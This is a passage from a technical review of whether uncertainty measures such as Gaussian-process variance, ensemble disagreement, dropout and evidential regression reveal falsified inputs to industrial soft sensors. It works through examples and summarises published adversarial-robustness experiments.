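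Most soft sensors have several inputs, and engineers often give each its own length scale. The mogp-emulator documentation page *Procedure* explains that a very large length scale makes the covariance almost independent of an input, which effectively removes that input from the model. If the input really is irrelevant, falsifying it doesn't bias the estimate. But an input that the estimate doesn't need can still help show that another reading is false.

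For example, suppose the training data for the two neighbouring thermometers lie densely along the line where both readings are equal, with negligible noise. If both length scales are 1, the variance at (1, −1) is 0.86, so the Gaussian process detects the broken correlation about as well as one could hope. If both are 3, the variance is only 0.20. The fit might also give the second thermometer a very long length scale, because its reading adds little once the first is known. The variance at (1, −1) is then about as low as at (1, 1), even though SPE is three times its limit.

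A long length scale may only mean that an input acts linearly, not that it is irrelevant, as Piironen and Vehtari note in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*. The glucose soft sensor models the linear part separately by adding a fitted linear function to the Gaussian process. Suppose that in such a model, raising one reading by one unit raises the linear part by 2, and the kernel's length scale for that reading is 10. Falsifying the reading by one unit then moves the input by only 0.1 length scales. Starting from a lone training input, this raises the variance from 0.010 to 0.020 and biases the estimate by about 2. The variance formula treats the fitted slope as exact, so the variance never exceeds s², however far the linear part extrapolates.

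The variance calculation also treats the length scales as exact, which is risky when there are many inputs and few samples. Espinel-Ríos and Duan had 400 current readings per sample. For glucose between 0 and 75 grams per litre, a Gaussian process using all 400 had a root-mean-square error of 0.28 grams per litre on the data it was fitted to and 15.70 on new concentrations. After they selected 42 of the readings, the error on new concentrations was 1.84. The 400-input model fitted 400 length scales to data from only 25 concentrations, so its near-perfect fit was not evidence that those length scales were meaningful.

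### Large data sets and learned features

Engineers use approximations when there are too many samples for the exact method, and some of these distort the variance. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds on artificial data with a gap in the middle. One replaces the training set with a smaller set of representative points, called inducing points. Its variance in the gap stayed high with either a thousand or a million training samples.

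The other approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random features, which turns the model into Bayesian linear regression on those features. The variance in the gap was large with a thousand samples, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the variance where data were plentiful. A linear model has a limited number of weights, and enough data in one region will determine them all, so its variance becomes small everywhere. Average leverage falls as p/n for the same reason. Adding more data from a plant's usual operating conditions could therefore weaken the model's warning about unusual ones.

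Deep kernels cause a different problem. For complex inputs such as images or long sensor histories, the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of similarity, so designers pass the inputs through a neural network and apply the kernel to its outputs, called features. The variance then measures distance between features. In a failure called feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a training input, and the variance is as low as it is for the training input.

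Training encourages the network to push the features of different inputs together. Once the model fits well, the main way left to improve the marginal likelihood is to shrink the complexity penalty, ½ log|K + σ²I|, which is smaller when features are closer. For two training inputs with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 if their features are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide. As the network pushes features together, inputs from outside the training data can end up with features similar to those of the training inputs.

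Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained deep-kernel classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested whether their uncertainty rose for photographs of house numbers. One unconstrained model classified 93.6 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. A version whose network had to roughly preserve distances between inputs scored 0.959. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. A second model's AUROC improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

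Regression experiments provide similar evidence. On 13 tabular datasets, Wizgall and colleagues measured how well each method's epistemic uncertainty ranked inputs by the true expected error. The rank correlation was 0.38 for an ordinary deep kernel and 0.65 for a related model with a distance-preserving network, although the two also differed in their final layer. Adding the distance-preserving constraint to four other methods that rely on a single network's features raised the correlation by about 0.10 in each. New deep kernels still include such constraints, as in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026). Networks that predict a mean and a variance directly may have the same weakness, since *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) argues that their features can collapse without any rise in the predicted uncertainty.

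With a deep kernel, the soft sensor's estimate and variance both depend on the features, so a forged vector biases the estimate only if its features differ from those of the true vector. If they match the features of a different training input, the soft sensor returns that input's estimate and low variance. The raw readings might still differ greatly from that training input, in which case a domain limit on the readings could catch a manipulation that the deep kernel misses.

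### Calibrated industrial models

The size of the variance can also be wrong on perfectly genuine inputs. Wizgall and colleagues split the expected squared error of an estimate into three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + spread of the plausible true functions + (estimate − best possible estimate)²

A Gaussian process's variance captures, at best, the second part. It leaves out the third, which comes from a poor choice of model or imperfect fitting. In the benchmark, every method tracked the spread more closely than the sum of the last two parts.

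Calibration compares the stated uncertainty with the actual errors. A well-calibrated model's 95 percent intervals contain the measured value about 95 percent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Engineers can correct a badly calibrated model afterwards, but they need laboratory values not used for training. Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* that plants can rarely spare any. They developed a method for sampling many plausible versions of a model, aiming to get calibrated intervals without a later correction.

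They tested it on a neural-network soft sensor for residual carbon monoxide in a full-scale ammonia plant, with 26 process measurements as inputs. They trained on the first 80 percent of the record and tested on the rest. The average gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.8 percentage points for their method, using 64 sampled models, and 10.6 points for Monte Carlo dropout, a popular shortcut that randomly switches off parts of one network. On a simulated penicillin fermentation, where the soft sensor was a linear model that took light spectra as inputs, the gaps were 4.3 and 14.2 points.

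Good calibration doesn't prove that a model recognises unfamiliar inputs. The comparison included a single network that estimated the noise but not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. Its calibration gap on the ammonia data was still only 3.2 points, much smaller than dropout's, though on the penicillin data it was 13.3 points. A simple correction, such as doubling every variance, can also improve calibration without improving the check. The inputs keep the same ranking, so if the threshold is doubled too, the same inputs trigger warnings.

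Calibration also depends on the readings being true. In the example with laboratory values of 0 and 2, falsifying a reading from 0 to 0.5 gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.67 to 1.51 for the next measurement. That interval may be calibrated when the reading really is 0.5, but here the laboratory would measure a value close to 0.

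## What does disagreement among several models show?

An ensemble is a group of models that estimate the same quantity. Engineers usually use the average of the estimates as the soft sensor's output and the spread of the estimates, called ensemble disagreement, as the warning score. Unlike Gaussian-process variance, this score depends on the laboratory values, because they shape each model's estimates. The experiments below use plant records, simulated faults and artificial data. Only one uses inputs designed to cause errors, and it uses them to train a soft sensor rather than to test a warning.

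### Why the members diverge

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. Engineers build a deep ensemble by repeating the training several times from different starting weights. The resulting networks all make predictions close to the laboratory values where those values are plentiful, but their predictions can differ elsewhere.

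Models that fit the same training data can disagree more once an input leaves the training range. Suppose there are two training samples, with a laboratory value of 0 at a reading of 0 and a value of 1 at a reading of 1. The formulas x, x² and x³ all fit perfectly. At a reading of 0.5 they give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, a variance of 0.02. At a reading of 2 they give 2, 4 and 8, a variance of 6.2. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, using ten networks trained on noisy samples of a cubic curve between −2 and 2.

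Random starting weights don't produce disagreement in a linear soft sensor such as the refinery's three-input formula, because least squares has a single best set of coefficients and every model would be identical. Engineers can instead fit each model to a different random resample of the training data. The disagreement is then approximately the noise variance times the leverage, so it is another version of the distance measure behind T².

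### Splitting the total variance

Many ensembles use members that each output an estimate and a noise variance. Imagine picking a member at random and then drawing a value from its predicted distribution. The value varies because each distribution has some width and because the distributions have different centres. These two contributions add up:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' estimates

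The first term approximates the aleatoric uncertainty and the second the epistemic uncertainty. Here are three invented cases with three members:

| Input | Estimates | Members' variances | Average variance | Variance of estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, little noise | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.057 |
| Familiar, much noise | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.25, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.283 | 0.007 | 0.290 |
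| Unfamiliar | 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.290 |

The last two inputs have the same total variance, so checking the total doesn't distinguish a noisy operating condition from an unfamiliar one. A check for manipulation should use only the variance of the estimates.

The variance among the models' estimates is a rough measurement when there are only a few models. Suppose the estimates at each input are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a manipulation doubles the standard deviation of that distribution. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a variance check would detect 51 percent of such manipulations with five models and 98 percent with 21.

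Calibration tests don't reveal this need for more members. On the ammonia plant data, Ma and colleagues found a calibration gap of 2.1 percentage points with four networks and 2.3 points with 128. Training and running more members takes proportionately more computation, which matters for large image models. It matters less here because the network that produced the ammonia estimates had only about 900 weights, and a soft sensor may have minutes between inputs.

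### Dropout and Bayesian networks

Monte Carlo dropout produces a spread of outputs from a single trained network. Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2020), in *Fault detection and identification using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, describe it for a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. Each pass switches off a random selection of inputs, internal units and outputs. The same parts must stay off for the whole sequence, because changing them at every time step can make the model unstable. After many passes, the engineer calculates the mean and spread of the results.

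The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. In a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, switching off each input with a probability of 10 percent, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives

variance = (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂²) ÷ 9

More training data would determine the weights more precisely but would not reduce this variance. The variance also does not depend on the signs of the readings, so for the two neighbouring thermometers it is the same at (1, 1) as at (1, −1), which T² flags because it breaks their correlation.

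Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and uses the data to narrow it. To make an estimate, the engineer draws many sets of weights and runs the network with each. The exact distribution after training is too complicated to calculate, so it has to be approximated, and the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on the approximation. A common one, mean-field variational inference, gives every weight its own mean and variance but ignores correlations between weights.

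That shortcut can also hide a broken correlation. For a linear model of the two thermometers, exact Bayesian regression with a broad prior gives epistemic variances of 1.05 and 20 at the two points. These values are in units of the noise variance divided by the number of samples, and they leave out the constant term. The second is much larger because the data determine the sum of the two weights well but their difference poorly. The mean-field approximation discards this information and gives 2 at both points. Networks with several layers are more complicated, so these figures illustrate the risk but can't be used to predict its size.

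Ma and colleagues compared all these methods on the ammonia and penicillin soft sensors. In the results below, every method except the single network used 64 networks, passes or sets of weights.

| Method | Calibration gap, ammonia (points) | Mean squared error, ammonia | Calibration gap, penicillin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.2 | 0.033 | 13.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.3 | 0.030 | 6.5 |
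| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.6 | 0.050 | 14.2 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 9.1 | 0.038 | 4.9 |
| Langevin sampling | 2.0 | 0.028 | 20.4 |
| Ma and colleagues' sampler | 0.8 | 0.025 | 4.3 |

Langevin sampling collects sets of weights while a model trains with added random noise. It was among the better methods on the ammonia data but the worst on the simulated penicillin fermentation, so a plant can't assume that a method will be well calibrated on its own data just because it was on other data. The mean-field method did well on penicillin, where the soft sensor was linear. This result doesn't contradict the thermometer example, because good calibration on genuine batches is weak evidence of how a method handles inputs with broken correlations.

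Dropout's gap on the ammonia data grew from 7.6 points with four passes to 10.9 with 128. More passes measure the dropout spread more precisely, but the spread itself was the wrong size. Dropout also made the estimates less accurate than the single network's.

### Evidential regression

Evidential regression, a method from 2020, avoids repeated runs altogether. One network outputs four numbers for each input: the estimate γ and three parameters, ν, α and β. Roughly speaking, ν represents the number of imaginary measurements that support the estimate. The uncertainties are

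aleatoric variance = β ÷ (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β ÷ (ν(α − 1))

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the data cannot determine all these parameters. The main part of the training objective measures how well a bell-shaped curve fits the laboratory values, and the width of that curve depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν) ÷ ν. With α = 2, for example, β = 1.5 and ν = 3 give an aleatoric variance of 1.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5. Using β = 0.5 and ν = 1/3 instead swaps the two variances without changing the fit.

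Training also penalizes high evidence where the error is large, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The penalty lowers ν faster where errors are larger, and Meinert and colleagues found that errors in the first rounds of training largely determine how small ν becomes. The epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each region. Meinert and colleagues also trained 50 networks on a cubic curve with added noise. Epistemic uncertainty was high outside the training range, as it should be, but the estimated noise standard deviation peaked at only about 0.7, when the true value was 3.

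Meinert and colleagues conclude that evidential regression is a heuristic and that only relative changes in its uncertainty are meaningful. This is less of a problem for a warning check than for an error bar, because engineers can set a warning threshold from clean data whatever the scale of the uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues consider such heuristics valuable when high uncertainty only means that a person makes the decision instead. The next section covers whether the uncertainty ranking remains reliable when someone alters the inputs.

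### How members can be wrong together

Each model's error has a part shared by all the models and an individual part. Averaging many models reduces the individual part, and disagreement measures only that part. The models can agree perfectly even if every estimate is 1.0 too high.

Models in an ensemble can share errors because they share training data. If the laboratory analyser read 0.3 too high during the training period, every member learned the same offset. The members also share inputs, so none can account for a change in feed composition that no sensor measures. Members with the same architecture may also extrapolate in the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the members as independent although they all train on the same data. The method relies on different starting weights and the randomness of training to make the members differ.

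In the earlier example of five inputs that always moved together, one formula used only the first input and another weighted all five equally. If an ensemble contained both, their estimates would disagree when someone raised only the first reading. But many training methods favour small weights, which would lead every member to weight the inputs equally. Raising the first reading would then raise every estimate by the same amount, while the true quantity stayed the same.

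Manipulation adds a separate error, since every member receives the same falsified reading. Suppose three members multiply a temperature by 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 and agree before the manipulation. Raising the temperature reading by 2 shifts their estimates by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The average bias is 2.0, but the variance of the estimates is only 0.007, the same as for the familiar inputs in the earlier table. Because all the members have learned the effect of temperature well, their estimates stay close together even though they are wrong. A later section covers the search for changes that produce the most bias with the least disagreement.

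Using separate sensors for each member would help. If the falsified reading reached only one of three members and shifted its estimate by 2, the average would shift by 0.67 and the variance of the estimates would be 0.89. However, each member would have fewer inputs and might be less accurate. Someone who could falsify readings for all three members could still shift their estimates together.

### What faults do to disagreement

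Mohammadi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that disagreement responds to faults. Their ensembles estimate a measured signal from other signals and raise an alarm when the estimate and the measurement differ too much. If the models in an ensemble disagree more than they do on 99 percent of the training data, the method treats the input as out of range and ignores the alarm. They tested the method on a simulated pair of water tanks, the exhaust treatment system of a heavy truck, and the air path of a petrol engine.

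In the water tanks, ignoring these alarms cut the false-alarm rate from 9.1 to 2.2 percent, but it raised the share of missed detections from 23.0 to 43.8 percent, because real faults also increased the disagreement. The 21-point rise suggests that disagreement was above its limit in at least a fifth of the moments when a comparison should have detected a fault. For the truck and the engine, the share of missed detections rose by about 9 points. All these faults were of kinds that occur by accident, such as leaks, clogged pipes and faulty sensors, so a manipulation designed to bias an estimate could produce quite different rates.

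The results also show that two uses of disagreement conflict. When disagreement is high, a diagnostic system may suppress an alarm because its estimate is unreliable, but a check for manipulation needs to raise a warning.

When the researchers replaced disagreement with a one-class support vector machine, the overall diagnostic error fell from 1.13 to 0.94 percent for the tanks and from 2.90 to 2.51 percent for the truck, but rose from 0.66 to 0.95 percent for the engine. They explain that an ensemble can miss an abnormal reading from an input that had little influence during training. The support vector machine covers every input but becomes less reliable when there are many inputs.

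### Ensemble-based applicability domains

Kaneko and Funatsu (2014) found that disagreement among the models in an ensemble can set a suitable applicability-domain limit for regression, the type of model used in soft sensors. They caution that engineers must also watch for bias, or systematic error, in the predicted values. Disagreement cannot reveal a bias that all the models share.

For classification, the applicability domain based on ensemble agreement was too wide. Classifiers with slightly different class boundaries disagree near those boundaries but agree far from them, even where there are no training data. Kaneko and Funatsu therefore first reject inputs in regions where training data are sparse, then use the ensemble only for the rest. They validated this approach on molecular data.

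Regression members' predictions usually diverge as they extrapolate, so they are less prone to this problem. But they can still agree in a region with no training data, for example if they all level off at the same value, and a density check would catch that case too. Neither the disagreement check nor the density check would catch the falsified temperature above if the altered vector were in a region with dense training data.

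The best evidence from a real soft sensor still comes from the distillation column at Mizushima, where the spread among several estimates detected 77.3 percent of abnormal moments. However, about 60 percent of its warnings were probably false.

### Neural soft sensors with built-in uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-aware soft sensor using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Lee, Bae and Kim (2021) present a soft sensor designed for unexpected situations and noisy inputs. It is a recurrent network trained with Bayesian methods, so each estimate comes with an interval. They report that its uncertainty estimates are more reliable than a standard soft sensor's, with no loss of accuracy. An operator could treat a wide interval as a warning, but reliable intervals on plant data don't show that the interval widens when someone falsifies a reading.

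Sun and colleagues use dropout in a fault detector that predicts the next value of every process variable. The detector's score is the squared distance between the actual and predicted values, scaled by the predicted covariance, so greater uncertainty makes an alarm less likely. If a reading differs from its prediction by 3 and the noise variance is 1, the score is 9. If dropout adds a variance of 3, the total variance is 4 and the score falls to 2.25. An unfamiliar input could raise the uncertainty enough to hide the discrepancy it causes, so a plant using this method to look for tampering should monitor the dropout variance separately. The detector also uses each actual reading to predict the next one, so a slow manipulation could shift the predictions along with the readings.

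*A Zero-Shot Soft Sensor Modeling Approach Using Adversarial Learning for Robustness* (Ding, Loo and colleagues, Monash University, 2023) presents a soft sensor that tolerates sensor faults without having seen any in training. Records of every possible fault are hard to obtain, so the researchers substituted adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model fail. They used these to train a two-stage recurrent network that takes uncertainty into account. In tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and on a real industrial multiphase flow process, accuracy did not fall significantly when sensors failed.

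This is the closest of these designs to a defence against manipulation, but the tests used sensor faults and measured accuracy. They don't show whether the uncertainty would reveal tampering, or how the network would handle new adversarial examples designed against its final version. A soft sensor that tolerates false readings may reduce the bias they cause, but staff would still need a warning to learn that someone was altering the readings.

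A more recent design uses a general-purpose language model. In *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples of process readings with the corresponding measured values, then had it estimate the value for new readings. They used this method to estimate penicillin concentration and the melt flow rate of polypropylene. In one version, they repeated each estimate ten times and calculated a confidence interval from the spread.

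These repetitions all query GPT-4o, whereas an ensemble combines separately trained models. The researchers also used the setting that minimises randomness in the output. If the examples stay the same between runs, a narrow interval may only mean that GPT-4o gives similar answers to the same prompt. A falsified reading in that prompt would affect all ten answers.

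## How well do the checks catch manipulations that ignore them?

Manipulations that ignore the checks should be the easiest to detect, because their designers do nothing to keep the warning score low, but published results range from nearly perfect detection to worse than guessing. Most come from classifiers, usually of images. Only two of the experiments below involve models that estimate a number, one a soft sensor and the other a network that estimates distances from photographs.

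### A detector built for a soft sensor

The closest evidence concerns the soft sensor for rotor deformation described earlier. Guo and colleagues (2026) used a detector to screen out input vectors with larger perturbations and passed the rest to a soft sensor they had retrained on inputs with small perturbations. They combined the two because detectors generally miss small perturbations.

The detector applies a test they call bidirectional consistency discrimination, which is not one of this report's three checks. Its results therefore show that larger manipulations of a soft sensor's inputs can be detectable, but not that variance, disagreement or a domain limit would detect them. For larger perturbations from four attacks, the results were:

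| Attack | Correct decisions (%) | Warnings that were right (%) | Manipulated inputs caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 99.63 | 98.95 | 99.45 |
| HGAA | 98.76 | 97.55 | 98.30 |
| KGAA (knowledge-guided attack) | 99.21 | 98.40 | 98.95 |
| KAGAN (uses a generative network) | 98.42 | 97.10 | 97.95 |

These figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the test inputs were manipulated, and that 0.3 to 1.4 percent of the others triggered false alarms. Manipulation would be far rarer in a plant. If one input in a thousand were manipulated, the KAGAN figures would mean about 14 false alarms for every correct warning.

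Retraining the soft sensor cut its mean absolute error on inputs with small perturbations by 30 to 70 percent, depending on the attack, and changed its error on normal inputs by less than 3 percent. Oddly, the retrained soft sensor was more accurate on perturbed inputs than on normal ones for all four attacks. Under HGAA, for instance, its error was 0.0136 on perturbed inputs and 0.0338 on normal ones. It may have learned to recognise traces that these particular attacks leave. If so, a new attack could do more damage. By design, small perturbations also don't trigger the detector's warning, so an operator would get a better estimate without learning that someone had altered the readings.

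### Gaussian processes on emails and handwritten digits

Early tests of uncertainty itself were somewhat encouraging. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) trained Gaussian processes to distinguish spam from ordinary email, malicious from harmless PDF files, handwritten 3s from 8s, and handwritten 1s from 9s. For each input, the Gaussian process gives a mean and a variance for a hidden score whose sign determines the class. The check rejected an input if either value fell outside the range that covered 95 percent of clean test inputs.

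One attack changed every feature of an email by the same amount, each in the direction that most weakened the correct answer. Where the paper gives two slightly different accuracies, the table shows both:

| Change to each feature | Emails classified correctly (%) | Emails rejected by the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 91.2–92.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 60.6–67.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 35.2–35.6 | 44.6 |
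| 0.2 | 35.0–35.2 | 100 |

The check caught every email altered by 0.2. But a change of 0.01 was enough to make the classifier wrong on about a third of emails, and the check rejected the altered emails no more often than clean ones. The result was similar for images of the digits 1 and 9, where a change of 0.2 reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance but the check rejected only 32 percent of the altered images.

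For the digits 3 and 8, the check rejected none of the images, even when a large change of 0.4 cut accuracy to about 50 percent. The kernel is probably the reason. The hidden score averaged only about 0.00000001 in size on clean images, which suggests that they were already many length scales from the training images. The variance there is close to its maximum, so altering an image cannot raise it much further.

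An attack that searches for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, was even harder to catch. Grosse and colleagues prepared these changes on neural networks and then applied them to the Gaussian process. The most damaging versions cut accuracy to between 53 and 62 percent on the emails and both pairs of digits. The check rejected at most 0.2 percent of the altered inputs, a smaller share than it rejected of clean inputs.

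Grosse and colleagues point out that the kernel also measures straight-line distance. The attack therefore minimises the same quantity that determines the variance, even though it wasn't designed to avoid a variance check. Grosse and colleagues suggest trying kernels based on other distances, but did not test any. The attack also stops soon after the input crosses the boundary between classes, where the hidden score is small and looks ordinary. A soft sensor has no such boundary, so this part of the explanation doesn't apply to it.

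### When an attack makes the model more confident

Classifiers can also become more certain under attack. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, studied this with a network that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs. They ran it 20 times per image with Monte Carlo dropout and compared two scores. One was the entropy of the average prediction, which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. The other was the mutual information:

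mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Mutual information measures how much the runs disagree, so it is the classifier's counterpart to the variance of an ensemble's estimates. If an image could be either a cat or a dog and every run gives each class a probability of one half, entropy is high but mutual information is low.

Against two attacks that alter the image over many steps, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73, but entropy scored only 0.05 to 0.07. An entropy score that low means the model's prediction was more certain for the altered image than for an unattacked one in over nine out of ten comparisons. Against a one-step attack, mutual information scored 0.53 to 0.56, and this fell to about 0.5, or chance, when Smith and Gal counted only the images that had changed the model's answer.

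Smith and Gal saw these results as evidence that uncertainty could help identify attacks, and disagreement did much better than entropy. But even an AUROC of 0.73 is low for an alarm. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a check with that AUROC and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would catch about 7 percent of altered images.

The attack's objective explains the extra confidence. To change the answer, an attack raises the probability of a wrong class, and the other probabilities must shrink because they add up to 1. A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. Mutual information, the disagreement score, can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so it is also at most 0.06 once the attack has pushed that prediction to 99–1.

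Smith and Gal also found that unfamiliar inputs don't always produce high uncertainty. They mapped a digit classifier's uncertainty over a two-dimensional space of generated images. In some regions far from the training data, the dropout network confidently classified meaningless shapes as digits. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of these overconfident regions.

Newer models still have this problem. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range cut its average accuracy across 16 image collections from 64 percent to under 6 percent. Attacks of this size also often lowered its uncertainty. Lu and colleagues retrained CLIP on attacked images so that its uncertainty would better reflect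 its errors. This raised accuracy under one strong set of attacks to 31 percent but lowered accuracy on normal images to 54 percent.

Lu and colleagues measured CLIP's epistemic uncertainty by the amount of evidence behind a prediction. Evidential classifiers work in a similar way, and their definition of doubt shows how it can stay low during an attack. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, give the standard formula:

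doubt = number of classes ÷ (number of classes + total evidence)

An unfamiliar input should produce little evidence and therefore high doubt. But the formula adds up the evidence for all classes, right or wrong. With two classes and 8 units of evidence for the correct one, the doubt is 2 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.2. If an altered input instead produces 8 units for the wrong class, the doubt is still 0.2.

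### Attacks on one member of an ensemble

How well an ensemble catches an attack can depend on which model the attacker targeted. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on four data sets and attacked a single network. They kept only images that this network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterwards. The attack changed no pixel by more than 8/255.

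Under a one-step attack, the entropy of the average prediction separated altered images from clean ones better than the epistemic measures did. This surprised the researchers, because epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reveal unfamiliar inputs. Under a stronger, multi-step attack, the epistemic measures did best. The attacked network was more certain about these altered images than about clean ones, while the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction was slightly higher.

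A possible explanation is that the multi-step attack fitted its changes closely to the one network, so the other nine were less affected and disagreed with it. A one-step change is cruder and may have affected all ten similarly. If so, disagreement detects attacks best when the attacker has a copy of only one of the networks. Schweighofer and colleagues expected attacks on the ensemble's average to give fairly similar results, because altered images often fool several networks of the same design, but they did not test this.

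Treating unusually low uncertainty as the warning sign worked well for the multi-step attack when uncertainty was measured by the attacked network's own entropy. But this rule depends on knowing in advance that the attack makes the network too certain, and it would fail against the one-step attack, which raises entropy. A plant could watch for scores that are either too low or too high, but this would cause more false alarms on ordinary inputs.

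### Attacks on numerical estimates

The depth-estimation test is closer to soft sensing because the model outputs numbers. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) trained an evidential network on more than 27,000 indoor photographs to estimate the distance to the object in each pixel. They then altered test photographs with a one-step attack of increasing strength. Errors and epistemic uncertainty both rose as the attack grew stronger, and the uncertainty was concentrated in the parts of the image with the largest errors.

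This is the most favourable regression result here, but it doesn't show how well an alarm would work. Amini and colleagues showed that uncertainty rises on average, but they reported no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate for the attacked images. They also said they weren't proposing a defence against state-of-the-art attacks. Each photograph gives thousands of uncertainty values, so averaging them can reveal a small increase that would be lost in the noise of a single value. A soft sensor usually gives only one value per input vector.

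There is still good reason to expect regression models to behave differently from classifiers. An attack on a soft sensor aims to push the estimate up or down, which does not require the members of an ensemble to agree. With the three members from the previous section, which multiply a temperature by 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, raising the reading by 4 instead of 2 doubles the bias to 4 and quadruples the variance from 0.007 to 0.027. Disagreement therefore rises with the size of the manipulation, whereas a classifier's entropy often falls. But the variance starts so low that even the larger bias might go unnoticed.

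### How size and direction affect a domain limit

None of the experiments in this section measured Gaussian-process variance or an applicability-domain limit on an attacked soft sensor. A calculation with the two neighbouring thermometers can still show what determines whether T² would respond. Their readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the 99 percent limit on T² is 9.21. Suppose both readings start at their average of 0, and an attacker changes each by the same amount in whichever direction raises the estimate.

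| Soft sensor's estimate | Change to the readings | Bias | T² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the readings | +1, +1 | 2 | 1.05 | pass |
| Sum of the readings | +2, +2 | 4 | 4.2 | pass |
| Difference between the readings | +0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 5.0 | pass |
| Difference between the readings | +1, −1 | 2 | 20 | warning |

The size of the change matters because, for readings that start at the average, T² grows with the square of the change, while the bias of a linear soft sensor grows in proportion to it. Halving the change therefore halves the bias but cuts T² to a quarter, which is enough to turn a warning into a pass in the last two rows. Similarly, a small shift close to a training input barely raises Gaussian-process variance, as in the earlier one-point example.

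The direction of the manipulation matters because an attacker who ignores the check follows the soft sensor's coefficients. If the coefficients lead the attacker to raise both readings together, the attack preserves their normal relationship and T² stays low, at 1.05 for a bias of 2. If the soft sensor depends on the difference between the readings, the same kind of attack breaks that relationship, and a bias of 2 gives a T² of 20. The same check could therefore protect two plants very differently, even if their thermometers and limits are identical.

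This also limits what image experiments can show about soft sensors. An image has thousands of pixels, and an attack can change each one slightly in a pattern that photographs rarely contain. A soft sensor with three inputs gives the attacker far fewer combinations. Whether the manipulated readings look unusual depends on how the three inputs normally vary together, which engineers can calculate for their own plant.

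### Testing a batch instead of a single input

A manipulation too small to detect in one input may be detectable when scores are averaged over many, because averaging cancels out some of the random variation. Suppose a manipulation raises a check's score by half a standard deviation on average. With normally distributed scores and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, checking inputs one at a time would catch about 3 percent of the manipulated ones. Averaging the scores of 10 independent inputs would raise the detection rate to 23 percent, and averaging 50 would raise it to 89 percent.

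*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to images. Its detector measures how much a batch of new inputs differs from a reference set of clean ones. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, it repeatedly mixes the two groups, splits them at random and recalculates the difference. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it raises a warning if the actual difference is larger than 95 percent of the random ones.

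An older test of this type compared only the average features of the two groups, meaning the values in a classifier's last hidden layer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the test's detection rate fell from 91 percent for batches of 100 altered images to 78 percent for 50 and 59 percent for 20. They found that the spread of the features can differ between altered and clean images even when the average is nearly the same. USAD therefore compares the spread in the two groups. It also adds small random noise to each image and compares how the features change.

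With batches of only ten images, USAD detected almost every attack that changed pixels by at most 4/255. Its detection rate was at least 24.8 percentage points higher than those of the earlier methods. The tests also included batches with as few as 20 percent of the images altered. However, a warning applies to the whole batch, so staff would still have to work out which inputs were false.

The delay could be acceptable in a plant. The depropanizer recorded an input vector roughly every half hour, so a batch of ten would take about five hours to collect, while laboratory values were at least four days apart on average. At the debutanizer, a batch of ten would take an hour, which is longer than the 45 minutes the analyser takes to report.

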